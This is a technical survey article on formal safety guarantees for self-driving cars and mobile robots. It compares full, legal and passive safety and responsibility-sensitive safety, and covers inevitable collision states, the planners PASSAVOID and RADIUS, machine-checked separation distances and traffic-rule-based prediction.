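# Legal safety and full safety in autonomous driving and robotics

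## Why an agent among others cannot promise to avoid every collision

Legal safety and passive safety are two standards for self-driving cars and mobile robots that engineers try to establish by mathematical proof. A vehicle has legal safety if it avoids every collision as long as other people act within the traffic rules. It has passive safety if it is standing still whenever a collision happens. (Car engineers also use "passive safety" for seat belts and airbags, a separate meaning.) Both are weaker than full safety, also called absolute safety in the robotics literature, which means that no collision ever occurs, whatever anyone else does. Engineers settle for the weaker standards because a machine that shares its space with other moving things can almost never achieve full safety.

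An autonomous car cannot promise to avoid every collision because another driver can hit it when it has no way to escape. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driving-technology company Mobileye, gives the example of a car surrounded by others on a busy highway. If a neighbouring car swerves into it, braking, accelerating and steering away all bring it closer to another car. The paper calls an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time, and no action in this position qualifies. Forbidding the car to get into this position would amount to "staying in the parking lot", as the paper puts it, because every highway with more than two lanes leads to it.

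*Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019) uses the same highway example and adds that, although any of the surrounding drivers could cause a crash on purpose, it is still possible to determine who was at fault. Designers who cannot rule out a crash can therefore try to ensure that their own vehicle would not be at fault.

### What a guarantee covers

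A proof about such a car begins with a safety specification, a precise statement of what must never happen. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey of learning systems with hard safety guarantees, turns the specification into a set of safe states and then checks each action before the controlled agent (the vehicle or robot whose behaviour the designer specifies) takes it. The check computes every state the action could lead to, and passes the action only if all those states are safe and each leaves open at least one further action that would also pass. By induction, an agent that starts in a state with a passing action and takes only passing actions always has another one available and stays safe. To simplify computation, the check usually uses a somewhat larger set of outcomes than the true one, so it rejects some harmless actions but never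 passes a dangerous one.

All of this holds relative to a model of the world, which must include everything in the surroundings that affects safety, including other drivers. Every guarantee therefore assumes, explicitly or not, a set of actions others might take, and the proof does not cover any action outside that set. But if the set includes everything a neighbouring car can physically do, the boxed-in car has no action that passes the safety check.

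Better hardware would not help the boxed-in car. *Will the Driver Seat Ever Be Empty?* (Fraichard, 2014) sorts the causes of robot collisions into hardware failures, software bugs, perception errors and reasoning errors, and studies only the last, assuming that everything else works. The boxed-in car likewise has perfect sensors and brakes, but it also makes no reasoning errors.

### Inevitable collision states

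A car driving at 100 km/h towards a wall a few metres away has not yet collided, but it is not safe. In *Inevitable Collision States*, Fraichard and Asama (2004) call a state like this an inevitable collision state, because every possible future motion of the agent ends in a collision. Formally, a state *s* is an inevitable collision state if and only if, for every sequence of controls φ that the agent could apply from now on, there is a time *t* at which the state φ(*s*, *t*) is a collision. A fully safe agent must avoid all of these states, and there are many more of them than there are collision states.

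The distance a robot needs to avoid a collision depends on how the other objects will move. *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) considers a robot moving in a straight line. At speed *v* and with maximum braking *a*, it needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop short of a fixed obstacle. At 20 metres per second, braking at 7 metres per second squared, this is about 29 metres. If the obstacle instead approaches at a constant speed *v*ᵦ, the robot must stop and then reverse until it is retreating as fast as the obstacle advances, which raises the distance to (*v* + *v*ᵦ)²/2*a*. With the obstacle also at 20 metres per second, this is about 114 metres. A robot that treats the obstacle as stationary will detect no danger when the gap falls below 114 metres, although no manoeuvre can then prevent a collision.

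The robot also has to look far enough ahead, and no fixed horizon is always far enough. Fraichard's 2014 report illustrates this with a trash compactor, in which a plate moves towards a robot that can escape only sideways. If the plate arrives in ten seconds and the robot needs four to reach the nearer exit, it must start within six seconds. After that it is in an inevitable collision state, although the plate will not touch it for another four seconds. The robot must therefore look ahead at least as long as it takes to decide and then to get out. With a wider and slower plate, the escape takes longer, and the necessary horizon can grow without limit.

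Checking the obstacles one at a time does not work either. Fraichard adds a second plate behind the first and a little to the side, which creates states from which the robot could escape either plate alone but not both. In traffic, a gap that lets a car avoid a truck may lead it into the path of a motorcycle.

In the 2007 paper, Fraichard examined the collision-avoidance methods behind several museum tour guide robots and an automated wheelchair, and found that every method ignored either the motion of other objects or what would happen beyond a fixed time horizon. The machines had nevertheless run in crowds for long periods without noticeable collision problems. Fraichard conjectured, as a provocation and without data, that this was because people had avoided the robots. If that is right, a good record among attentive adults is weak evidence of what the robot itself can guarantee.

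### When nobody knows what the others will do

A designer with a complete model of the future can, in principle, solve the problem by computing the inevitable collision states and planning around them, but this can be very hard in practice. Reif and Sharir's *Motion Planning in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* shows that planning a path for a disc of limited speed among rotating obstacles in three dimensions is PSPACE-hard, even when the planner knows every obstacle's movements in advance. No efficient algorithm is known for any PSPACE-hard problem. The paper also gives an efficient method for a fixed number of polygons gliding across a plane.

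A robot cannot know in advance how people will move. A cautious designer can treat every position that a person or vehicle could reach as occupied, but this region grows over time. *Motion Safety with People* (Fraichard, 2015) explains that the regions eventually cover the whole environment, so every path the robot could take runs into a place where somebody might be. Every state is then an inevitable collision state, and a planner that requires a guarantee finds no plan. Planning becomes possible again if the designer assigns probabilities to the positions and minimises the risk of collision, but this gives no strict guarantee of safety.

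This argument applies only to paths fixed in advance, but a robot can watch where a person goes and dodge. In a large empty hall, a fast robot could avoid one slow pursuer forever, even though the pursuer could eventually reach any point on the floor. The growing regions therefore rule out a method of proving safety, but do not by themselves show that every robot can be caught. For the boxed-in car, reacting quickly does not help, because its neighbours are a metre or two away and leave it no free space to move into.

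### Where full safety is provable

Full safety is possible in some settings. Many of the results concern the asteroid avoidance problem, which Reif and Sharir named after the video game. In this problem, the obstacles move at fixed, known velocities without rotating, and they do not react to the robot. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) summarises earlier results. In three dimensions, a robot can always avoid the asteroids if it is faster than they are. In two dimensions, it can do so if and only if they first appear beyond a "threat horizon", a distance that depends on their number, sizes and speeds. For obstacles that move arbitrarily, Lumelsky and Tiwari found that the robot's top speed must be a certain multiple of theirs.

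Such guarantees can be reliable when their conditions are met. *Guaranteeing Safety in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, a University of Maryland technical report, describes a simulated robot called Dodger whose planner relies on conditions of this type and allows for its own worst-case computing time. In more than ten machine-weeks of testing, none of the well over a million obstacles hit Dodger.

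Bouraine and colleagues remark that the assumptions rarely hold in the real world. A car on a highway travels about as fast as the cars around it, not several times faster, and its speed along the lane does little to help it avoid a car coming from the side. A threat horizon is no more realistic, because obstacles can appear at close range. Children step out from behind parked vans, and cars emerge from side streets. In a hospital corridor, a door can open a metre from a robot that has good reason to move at walking pace.

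Another approach is to control every moving object. Bouraine and colleagues mention schemes that coordinate a whole fleet of robots so that no two collide. The guarantee holds only while nothing outside the scheme moves among them. A closed warehouse might meet that condition, but a public street can't while people drive, cycle and walk on it.

### Four specifications in one scheme

The remaining option is to guarantee less. Every specification discussed so far requires that a certain event never happen, whatever others do within a set of allowed actions. A designer can weaken such a specification by allowing others fewer actions, as legal safety does, or by ruling out a narrower event, as passive safety and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) do. RSS, a model proposed by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, assigns responsibility for a crash to whoever failed to make the response it prescribes.

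| Specification | What others may do | What must never happen |
|---|---|---|
| Full safety | Anything physically possible | Any collision |
| Legal safety | Only what the traffic rules allow | Any collision |
| Passive safety | Anything physically possible | A collision while the controlled agent is moving |
| RSS | Anything physically possible | A collision for which the controlled agent is responsible |

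Under the entry "anything physically possible", Bouraine and colleagues assume nothing about where other objects are heading, but they do assume a maximum speed. The RSS definition of a proper response also includes assumptions about other drivers, such as how hard the car ahead will brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a driver who allowed for unlimited braking would have to treat every car in front as if it stood still, and traffic could not flow. The term "legal safety" is older than RSS and appears in the title of Vanholme's French doctoral dissertation, *Highly Automated Driving on Highways based on Legal Safety* (2012).

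Full safety implies all the others, because if no collision ever occurs, then none occurs among law-abiding drivers, none occurs while the agent is moving, and the agent is responsible for none. Neither legal safety nor passive safety implies the other.

If a wrong-way driver hits a car head-on while the car is driving at a steady speed in its own lane, the crash breaches passive safety because the car was moving. It does not breach legal safety, though, because wrong-way driving is not on the list of lawful behaviour.

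A car can also have passive safety without legal safety. Suppose a car doing 20 metres per second pulls into the fast lane 50 metres ahead of another doing 30, and immediately brakes to a halt at 7 metres per second squared. The driver behind is within the speed limit, takes one second to react and then brakes equally hard. The front car stops after just under three seconds, and about a third of a second later the other car hits it at roughly 15 metres per second, over 50 km/h. The front car has kept passive safety because it was stationary on impact, but it has not kept legal safety, because the driver behind broke no rule and a court might well blame the car that stopped. Bouraine and colleagues acknowledge that passive safety has a trivial solution, which is to brake, stop and never move again. A car that did this would have passive safety even in a fast lane, whatever other drivers did.

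The two standards also differ for the boxed-in car. At 30 metres per second, with the same brakes, it needs more than four seconds to stop, and a neighbour can swerve into it in a fraction of that time. It therefore has no passive safety either while it keeps moving in that position. It can still be legally safe, because the rules forbid the swerve, and it can still satisfy RSS. Passive safety suits slow robots that can stop before anything reaches them. To prove a car safe in dense, fast traffic, a designer has to rely on the rules or on who would be responsible for a collision.

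The literature does not always distinguish legal safety from passive safety. In the 2023 journal version of their survey, Krasowski and colleagues describe it as common practice to weaken specifications "to legal or passive safety". They explain both by saying that violations other agents make inevitable are not the agent's fault and so do not count as unsafe. This explanation fits legal safety but not passive safety, which depends only on whether the agent was moving when the collision happened, regardless of fault.

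Krasowski and colleagues then cite a 2020 paper on autonomous driving by Pek and colleagues and a 2012 journal article on robotics by Bouraine and colleagues as examples of proofs of legal safety. The robotics citation is a mistake. The journal article, *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*, proves passive safety, meaning that the robot will be at rest if a collision takes place. This guarantee doesn't refer to traffic rules, and it allows collisions with people who have done nothing wrong. In the simulations Bouraine and colleagues ran for their conference paper, with 22 objects moving blindly around the robot, collisions occurred, and the robot was standing still each time.

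## The case for guaranteeing only that the robot is at rest when struck

Even if a designer cannot guarantee that a robot will avoid every collision, they can guarantee that it will be at rest when one happens. Bouraine and colleagues defend this standard, called passive safety, with the maxim "better guarantee less than guarantee nothing". They take the term from a 2009 article on vehicle navigation in cities by Maček, Vasquez-Govea, Fraichard and Siegwart, which also introduced passive-friendly safety, a stricter standard that requires the robot to stop early enough for others to stop or steer clear. Several earlier planners had kept a braking manoeuvre available, but Bouraine and colleagues wanted a proof that would hold for any robot dynamics, any shape of sensor coverage and any behaviour of the surrounding objects, provided that the objects stay below a known top speed.

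They give two reasons for guaranteeing only passive safety, which means that the robot is at rest when struck. Passive safety is achievable where full safety is not, for example in a crowded hall where nobody knows which way anyone will turn. And if every moving object had it, there would be no collisions. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, add that stopping the robot makes the impact smaller. If a robot moves at 1 metre per second towards a person who is approaching it at 2 metres per second, stopping the robot lowers the closing speed from 3 to 2 metres per second, which cuts the energy of the impact by more than half.

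### Braking inevitable collision states

If a robot's model cautiously assumes that the people around it might go anywhere, every state is an inevitable collision state, and the concept no longer helps the robot choose between states. In *Relaxing the Inevitable Collision State Concept*, Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2011) therefore defined a narrower kind of danger, the braking inevitable collision state, in which every braking manoeuvre open to the robot leads to a collision before the robot has stopped. Formally, *s* is such a state if and only if, for every braking manoeuvre φ that starts in *s* and brings the robot to rest after a time *T*, φ(*s*, *t*) is a collision at some time *t* with 0 ≤ *t* < *T*. A robot that avoids these states has passive safety.

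Because collisions from time *T* onwards do not count, a stationary robot is never in a braking inevitable collision state, even if something is pressing against it. The robot also needs to look ahead only for the duration of its longest braking manoeuvre, whereas full safety can require an unlimited horizon. At 15 metres per second, with a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, that manoeuvre takes a little over two seconds.

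The program that checks a state does not have to try every way of braking. If it tries nine manoeuvres and finds one that is collision-free, the state is safe. If all nine fail, a tenth might still have worked. The program therefore sometimes rejects a safe state, but it never accepts a dangerous one.

The check also has to allow for what the robot can't see. A laser scanner has a limited range, and a parked van hides whatever is behind it. Bouraine and colleagues treat every point on or beyond the edge of the visible area as an object that might set off in any direction at top speed *V*. After *t* seconds, the object could be anywhere in a disc of radius *Vt* around its starting point. As the discs grow, they cover more of the area that the robot has seen to be free. They eventually cover all of it, but if the robot only has to stop before it is hit, the free area needs to last for just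 a second or two.

Only the discs that start at the edge of the visible area matter for the computation. Anything from farther away has to cross the edge before it can reach the robot, and by then the discs from the edge already cover everywhere it could go.

How much room this leaves the robot to move depends on what its sensors can distinguish. If they can distinguish a wall from a person, the program can treat the wall as stationary. In the 2012 version the robot cannot tell them apart, so it treats every wall as something that might move toward it at speed.

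### PASSAVOID

Bouraine and colleagues built the navigation program PASSAVOID on this check. In each short time step, it chooses one control (an acceleration and a steering rate), which the robot holds until the next step.

1. The program collects a sample of candidate controls. It makes sure to include the opening controls of the braking manoeuvres that it knows to be safe from the current state.
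2. For each candidate, it computes the robot's motion over the coming step and tests it for collisions with the growing discs.
3. It then tests the state at the end of the step. The candidate passes if the robot could still brake to a halt from there without hitting anything on the way.
4. It picks one of the candidates that passed both tests. Any of them will do for safety, so the choice can serve another purpose, such as getting closer to a goal.

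The guarantee requires that some candidate always passes, which Bouraine and colleagues prove by induction. They consider braking manoeuvres made of pieces that each last exactly one time step, so that the program can carry them out. A state is safe if such a manoeuvre exists and is free of collisions until the robot stops. In a safe state, the first piece of that manoeuvre is an admissible control. If the robot applies it, the rest of the manoeuvre is still a collision-free way to stop, so the next state is safe too. The robot starts at rest, which is a safe state, so it always has an admissible control. New sensor readings don't invalidate the proof, because the discs already covered everywhere the objects could move in the meantime.

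Many collision-avoidance programs test a sample of controls, so they can miss the only acceptable one. PASSAVOID prevents this in the first step by including the safe braking controls in the sample.

Bouraine and colleagues tested the program in two simulated settings. In the first, which works like a compactor, the robot can move only along a line between a fixed object and one moving towards it. The robot is in an ordinary inevitable collision state from the start, since it will be caught between the two whatever it does. PASSAVOID slows the robot as the moving object approaches, stops it, and backs it away, then brings it to rest again as it nears the fixed object. The moving object hits the robot seven seconds into the run, while the robot is standing still. The simulation then lets the object pass through the robot, which drives on. A real robot would have been crushed even though it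 had stopped.

The second setting is the blind crowd described earlier, in which objects hit a stationary robot. The 22 objects move at up to 15 metres per second and do not react to one another or to the robot, a car-like vehicle that has a sensing range of 80 metres. The program favoured controls that kept the robot moving, so that it would not simply stand still. At its top speed of 15 metres per second, the robot needs about 16 metres to stop, and an object can travel 32 metres in that time. The robot can therefore drive at top speed only with about 50 metres of free space around it. On a laptop of the time, checking one state among 22 objects took 138 milliseconds on average.

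Bouraine and colleagues present these runs as a proof of concept and base their case on the formal proof. They concede that PASSAVOID does not plan ahead and may lead the robot into an avoidable collision, although the robot will have stopped by then. A follow-up paper, *Passively Safe Partial Motion Planning for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views*, replaces the step-by-step choice with a planner that repeatedly computes a stretch of path towards a goal, with the same guarantee.

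Universal passive safety would prevent all collisions between moving objects. Two stationary bodies cannot come into contact, so if two passively safe robots collided, at least one would have been moving, which its own guarantee rules out. The only contact still possible is at zero speed, when a robot touches another at the instant it comes to rest. This proof requires every moving object to be passively safe, including people, who offer no such guarantee.

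### A machine-checked proof and a distance to keep

The proof for PASSAVOID assumes that the program can compute the robot's motion correctly. Mitsch and colleagues instead started from the equations of motion. They modeled both the robot's decisions and its continuous movement between them, and proved passive safety for the model in KeYmaera, a theorem prover that checks each step of the argument.

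The modelled robot drives forward along curves. It can brake at a rate of at least *b*, accelerates at no more than *A*, and makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. Obstacles may change direction at any time but never exceed a speed *V*. At each decision the robot may brake fully, stay put if it is stationary, or, if every obstacle is far enough away, choose a new curve and accelerate. The proof covers every choice of curve and every obstacle movement the model allows, and it holds for any values of *b*, *A*, ε and *V*.

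At its centre is a condition that must hold whenever the robot is moving at a speed *v*:

distance to the obstacle > *v*²/2*b* + *Vv*/*b*

The first term is the robot's braking distance, and the second is how far the obstacle can travel in the time *v*/*b* that the robot needs to stop. Once the gap exceeds the required distance, full braking keeps it above that distance until the robot has stopped, because the gap closes at a rate of at most *v* + *V* while the required distance shrinks at exactly *v* + *V*.

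Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, near a person who moves at up to 2 metres per second. To stop before the person can reach it, the robot needs a gap of 1²/(2 × 2) + 2 × 1/2 = 1.25 metres. Only 25 centimetres of this is the robot's braking distance. The other metre is how far the person can move in the half second the robot takes to stop.

A robot that is about to accelerate needs more room, because it may not reconsider for another ε seconds. In that time it travels up to *v*ε + *A*ε²/2. It also gains speed that it will have to lose again, and the obstacle keeps coming throughout. Mitsch and colleagues add all this up to get the full condition for accelerating:

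distance > *v*²/2*b* + *Vv*/*b* + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*A*ε²/2 + ε(*v* + *V*))

If the robot in the example can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared and decides every 50 milliseconds, the last term adds about 23 centimetres, for a total of 1.48 metres. With a half-second cycle, the term adds 2.44 metres, so the robot needs almost 3.7 metres before it may speed up. The cycle includes sensor and motor delays as well as computing time, so a slow camera can increase the required distance more than weak brakes do.

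The condition can also give a speed limit for a known distance. If a robot passes one metre from a closed door, and somebody might come through it at 2 metres per second, the robot's limit is about 0.83 metres per second, ignoring the control cycle. At half a metre from the door, the limit drops to about 0.45 metres per second. These speeds are tolerable in a hospital corridor. On a country road, suppose a car can brake at 7 metres per second squared and allows for others moving in any direction at 25 metres per second. It would have to slow to about 0.55 metres per second to pass within two metres of an oncoming car. Under this model, universal passive safety would prevent collisions mainly by bringing traffic almost to a standstill.

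The guarantee also fails if somebody moves faster than the assumed *V*. A person running at 5 metres per second could cover the example's 1.25 metres in a quarter of a second, but the robot needs half a second to stop. Raising *V* to 5 metres per second restores the guarantee but increases the distance to 2.75 metres for everyone, including people standing still.

Mitsch and colleagues prove several variants that waste less space or assume less about the hardware. In the basic version, the gap must exceed the required distance along one of two fixed axes, which can demand up to about 1.4 times the necessary distance when the obstacle lies diagonally between them. The basic version also ignores the shape of the robot's path. A refined condition accounts for the fact that a robot driving in a small circle at 4 metres per second may never get more than 64 centimetres from where it started. Other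 versions allow for errors in the measured position and speed and for brakes that respond more weakly than intended.

Under ordinary passive safety, a robot with someone close behind it has to stop, even if it could drive away from them. A variant that Mitsch and colleagues call passive orientation safety makes the robot responsible only for obstacles it could see when it chose its curve, and requires it to be able to stop within the area it could see. If an obstacle comes from outside that area and hits the moving robot, the obstacle is at fault. They recommend this variant for places with lanes, where others can easily tell which way the robot is going and what it can see. It departs from ordinary passive safety because it permits some collisions while the robot is moving and justifies them by assigning responsibility.

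A robot that never moves is safe, but it also never gets anywhere. One proof addresses this problem by showing, in a model of an intersection, that a robot can cross the path of a moving obstacle without a collision. The proof assumes that the obstacle never drops below a minimum speed, since an obstacle that parked in the intersection could block the robot forever.

KeYmaera can prove that the model never breaks the rule, but it cannot prove that the model fits a particular robot on a particular floor. Mitsch and colleagues therefore turn the proved conditions into monitors that check the real robot as it runs. Such a monitor can also supervise other control programs, because it tests each decision regardless of how the program reached it. If the program is a neural network trained by trial and error, the monitor does the same job as the action checks that Krasowski and colleagues survey.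 When the network proposes an unsafe acceleration, the robot brakes instead.

### Planners that call the same property "not at fault"

In *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments*, Vaskov, Kousik and colleagues define a moving robot as not at fault if it is not touching any obstacle, and a stationary robot as never at fault. This is the same as passive safety. The definition contains no traffic rules, so "not at fault" is not a legal judgement, and it applies even to a car that has stopped in a fast lane. Vaskov and colleagues write that a stricter definition could require the robot to leave others enough room to brake or swerve, but would need assumptions about how they react.

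They contribute a planner that keeps a moving robot within this definition in real time. Computing everywhere a robot might end up takes too long on the road, so they do most of the computation beforehand. They consider a family of trajectories, each described by a speed and a turning value and ending with the robot braking to a stop. They then compute a forward reachable set for the whole family, which contains every place the robot could be at each moment, allowing for error in following its intended path. A polynomial in time, position and the two trajectory values represents this set, and it is at least 1 wherever the robot could be.

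On the road, the planner receives a prediction of where the obstacles will be and feeds points from it into the polynomial. It keeps only the trajectories for which the polynomial's value is below 1 at every point, and chooses the best of them. If it finds none within half a second, the robot brakes using the manoeuvre at the end of its previous trajectory, which the planner has already checked.

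Checking a finite number of points is enough for a strict guarantee. The planner adds a margin around each obstacle and spaces the points on its outline so closely that the robot cannot reach the obstacle between two of them. It spaces the times of its checks in the same way. With a time margin equivalent to 10 centimetres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, it has to check every 40 milliseconds. Every moment is then within 20 milliseconds of a check, and the robot and the obstacle can close by at most 10 centimetres in that time.

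The guarantee depends more on the prediction than PASSAVOID's does. Bouraine and colleagues assume only a top speed, whereas Vaskov and colleagues assume that the prediction contains every obstacle at every moment, and they don't explain how to produce one. Using growing discs as the prediction would give much the same guarantee as PASSAVOID's. If the prediction instead assumes that pedestrians stay on the pavement, the robot can drive faster, but it may still be moving when it hits somebody who steps off.

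Vaskov and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trials for each of two robots, a Segway and a small electric vehicle, with between one and ten moving obstacles. They compared their planner with a state lattice planner, which searches a grid of ready-made path segments and checks for collisions only at separate points. Their planner had no at-fault collisions with either robot. The Segway reached its goal in every trial and the electric vehicle in 90.7% of them. Obstacles sometimes trapped the electric vehicle, which could not reverse or turn on the spot. With the state lattice planner, the Segway had at-fault collisions in 7.6% of trials and reached its goal in 92.4%, while the electric vehicle collided in 17.2% and reached its goal in 77.3%.

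The state lattice planner's collision rates depend partly on its safety margins, which the researchers enlarged only until it collided in fewer than 10% of Segway trials and 20% of electric vehicle trials. Larger margins would probably have prevented more collisions but reduced progress. In trials where both planners reached the goal, the planner with the safety proof was slower, averaging 1.17 metres per second against 1.37 for the Segway and 2.18 against 2.87 for the electric vehicle.

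The team also demonstrated the planner on the real machines. The Segway drove indoors at up to 1.5 metres per second, and the electric vehicle drove outdoors at up to 3 metres per second with a safety driver. The moving obstacles were simulated, so these runs tested whether the real robots followed their plans closely enough, but not whether they could detect people and predict their movements.

### Accepting a small risk of being at fault

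The reachable sets in this planner come from a simplified model of the robot plus a bound on its error, and it is hard to be sure the bound is right. *REFINE* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2022) instead computes the sets from a full model of the vehicle, including its tyre forces, and uses a controller that compensates for errors in the model. REFINE still has to avoid every place where an obstacle might be, which leaves little of the road to drive on if the prediction includes very unlikely places.

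*RADIUS* (Liu, Adu and colleagues, 2023) relaxes this requirement. Its planner treats each obstacle's position as a probability distribution, and counts the vehicle as not at fault if it is stationary or if the total probability of a collision during the planned motion is at most a chosen threshold. Computing this probability exactly would take too long, so RADIUS uses an upper bound that it can calculate quickly for many kinds of distribution.

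They tested it on a simulated three-lane highway with three stationary obstacles and between 5 and 25 moving vehicles. The car had to cover 1,000 metres without crashing or stopping. They set the threshold at 5% and ran 10,000 trials with each planner. REFINE, which does not account for probabilities, had to avoid a box around each obstacle that extended five standard deviations from its expected position. CCPBA and Cantelli MPC are two other planners that limit the probability of a collision.

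| Planner | Completed 1,000 m | Crashed | Stopped without crashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIUS | 80.3% | 0.8% | 18.9% |
| REFINE | 61.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| CCPBA | 44.5% | 0.4% | 55.1% |
| Cantelli MPC | 25.6% | 74.4% | 0.0% |

Cantelli MPC did so badly partly because it has no braking manoeuvre to fall back on. When it finds no acceptable plan, it holds its speed and keeps searching, whereas the other three methods stop. As a result, it sometimes hits the car in front.

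Liu and colleagues label the last column "safely stop", which is correct by their definition. But REFINE, the only planner with no crashes, stopped on a busy highway in 39% of trials. Under a standard that excludes what happens to a stationary car, all of these stops count as safe.

In a second experiment, the car had to turn left across oncoming traffic. With a threshold of 1%, it never crashed in 1,000 trials and took 8.9 seconds on average. With a threshold of 50%, it took 5.9 seconds and crashed in 4.4% of trials. The crash rate was far below the threshold because RADIUS overestimates the risk.

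The formal guarantee for RADIUS limits the risk of each plan separately, although the theorem is worded as keeping the risk at or below the threshold "for all time". Each plan covers a few seconds of driving, and the risks accumulate from plan to plan. At 5% per plan, the bounds for twenty plans add up to 100%, so the theorem puts no useful limit on the risk of a long drive. The original not-at-fault guarantee does not have this problem, because zero risk per plan remains zero over any number of plans.

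### Speed and separation monitoring

The method is not limited to vehicles. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers have computed suitable reachable sets for robot arms and for quadrotors. In factories, a simpler form of passive safety is already part of an international standard. ISO 10218:2025, the safety standard for industrial robots, describes a way of working near people called speed and separation monitoring, which it took over from an earlier technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. A robot may keep moving only while the nearest person is farther away than a protective separation distance:

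*S* = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*

*S*ₕ is how far the person can travel while the robot reacts and stops, *S*ᵣ is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and *S*ₛ is its braking distance. *C* allows for a hand or arm that reaches past the sensor before the sensor registers it, and *Z* allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. Every term except *C* has a counterpart in the conditions that Mitsch and colleagues proved. If the system does not measure the person's speed, it has to treat them as moving straight at the robot at 1.6 metres per second.

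Suppose an arm moves towards a person at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react, and then needs 0.5 seconds and 25 centimetres to stop. The first three terms are then 0.96, 0.10 and 0.25 metres, so the arm must stop if the person comes within 1.31 metres plus the two allowances. The person can then walk up to the stopped arm and touch it, and the arm may start again by itself once they have moved away.

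The rule applies regardless of who caused the approach, so the robot stops for a worker who wanders into its area by mistake as well as for one who has a job to do there. The standard also offers an alternative, power and force limiting, that gives up passive safety altogether. Under this alternative, the arm may still be moving when it touches somebody, as long as the contact stays below set limits on force and pressure for each part of the body.

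## The case for guaranteeing safety against every lawful move of others

Two drivers on a country road pass each other at full speed because each expects the other to stay in lane. A car designed for passive safety cannot rely on that expectation. Vanholme, Gruyer and colleagues (2011) proposed building it into automated cars in *A legal safety concept for highly automated driving on highways*. They introduced the standard of legal safety so that automated and human drivers could share highways.

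Vanholme condensed the articles of the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic that matter on a highway into ten rules. Most countries base their traffic law on this United Nations treaty. Several of the rules limit where other vehicles can go. Drivers must leave enough distance to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes hard, and they may not reverse or drive against the traffic. A driver who changes lanes to overtake must not hinder vehicles already in the other lane, and vehicles entering the highway must give way to those on it. Other rules cover matters such as lights, the driver's fitness and emergency vehicles.

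The system uses these rules to predict the paths of the vehicles it can detect. It also adds "phantom" vehicles just beyond the range of its sensors, such as a fast car coming up from behind, so that it does not pull out in front of a real one. Vanholme did not want safety to depend on cars broadcasting their planned paths to each other, because some road users would have no transmitter and a car would have to trust data from strangers. Traffic rules already coordinate people who signal to each other with little more than indicators and brake lights.

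Vanholme concluded that no collisions would happen on highways if everyone obeyed the traffic rules, but also wanted the car to drive defensively, because people break those rules. Vanholme's system allows for other vehicles exceeding the speed limit, and if a slower vehicle signals a move into the car's lane, the system assumes it will change lanes even without priority. The system does not allow for slower vehicles changing lanes without signaling, because then the car could never overtake, or for a group of wrong-way drivers, because then it could not drive at all. If either happens anyway, the car brakes as hard as it can.

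A computer needs more exact rules than a treaty provides. *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, by Rizaldi and Althoff, translated part of Vanholme's list into formal logic with the theorem prover Isabelle. The convention tells drivers to keep to the rightmost lane except when overtaking, so Rizaldi and Althoff had to define overtaking. It begins when a corner of the car touches the lane divider while another vehicle is in front, and it ends when the car is completely back in its original lane with that vehicle behind it. With such definitions, a program can check a car's recorded movements against the rules after a crash. They hoped this would settle who was liable.

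### Predicting every lawful position

A car can also use the rules before a crash, to check each planned movement while it drives. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated an early form of this on test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) developed a version for city streets. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020), a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), describes the method and most of the experiments in detail. In the thesis, a planned movement is safe if the car provably won't collide with anyone, whatever lawful moves others make.

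The Munich researchers turned to proof because test driving cannot cover enough situations. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff cite an estimate that a self-driving car would need 440 million test kilometres to show with 95% confidence that it performs better than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and would have to start again after every major software change. They also estimate that ten other road users on five lanes can produce about 10⁸² situations, even if each speed, position or other variable has only 20 possible values.

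Their software therefore predicts regions instead of single paths. For each road user, it computes a region containing every position that person or vehicle could occupy at each moment, given the measured position and speed and a list of behavioural assumptions. This is a set-based prediction. The thesis uses the following assumptions:

| Road user | Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles and cyclists | Acceleration and braking stay below a maximum | Physics |
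| | No reversing | Vienna Convention |
| | No further acceleration above the speed limit times a chosen "speeding factor" | Vienna Convention |
| | No leaving the road, and no changing into a lane for oncoming traffic | Vienna Convention |
| | A safe distance when driving behind the automated car or merging in front of it | Vienna Convention |
| | No endangering the automated car while it overtakes, for example by accelerating | Vienna Convention |
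| Pedestrians | Acceleration stays below a maximum | Physics |
| | Walking speed stays below a maximum | ISO standard |
| | When walking along the road, no use of it beyond a narrow strip at the edge | Vienna Convention |
| | When crossing, a roughly perpendicular path | Vienna Convention |

These assumptions make the regions much smaller. Suppose a car is driving at 10 metres per second and can brake or accelerate at 8 metres per second squared. In three seconds, it could physically be anywhere from 6 metres behind its current position to 66 metres ahead. If it may not reverse, it will be at least 6 metres ahead, because it needs that distance to stop. If it may not exceed 50 km/h, it will be at most 41 metres ahead. The two rules cut the stretch that the automated car has to avoid from 72 metres to about 35, and the lane rule keeps that stretch on the other car's side of the road.

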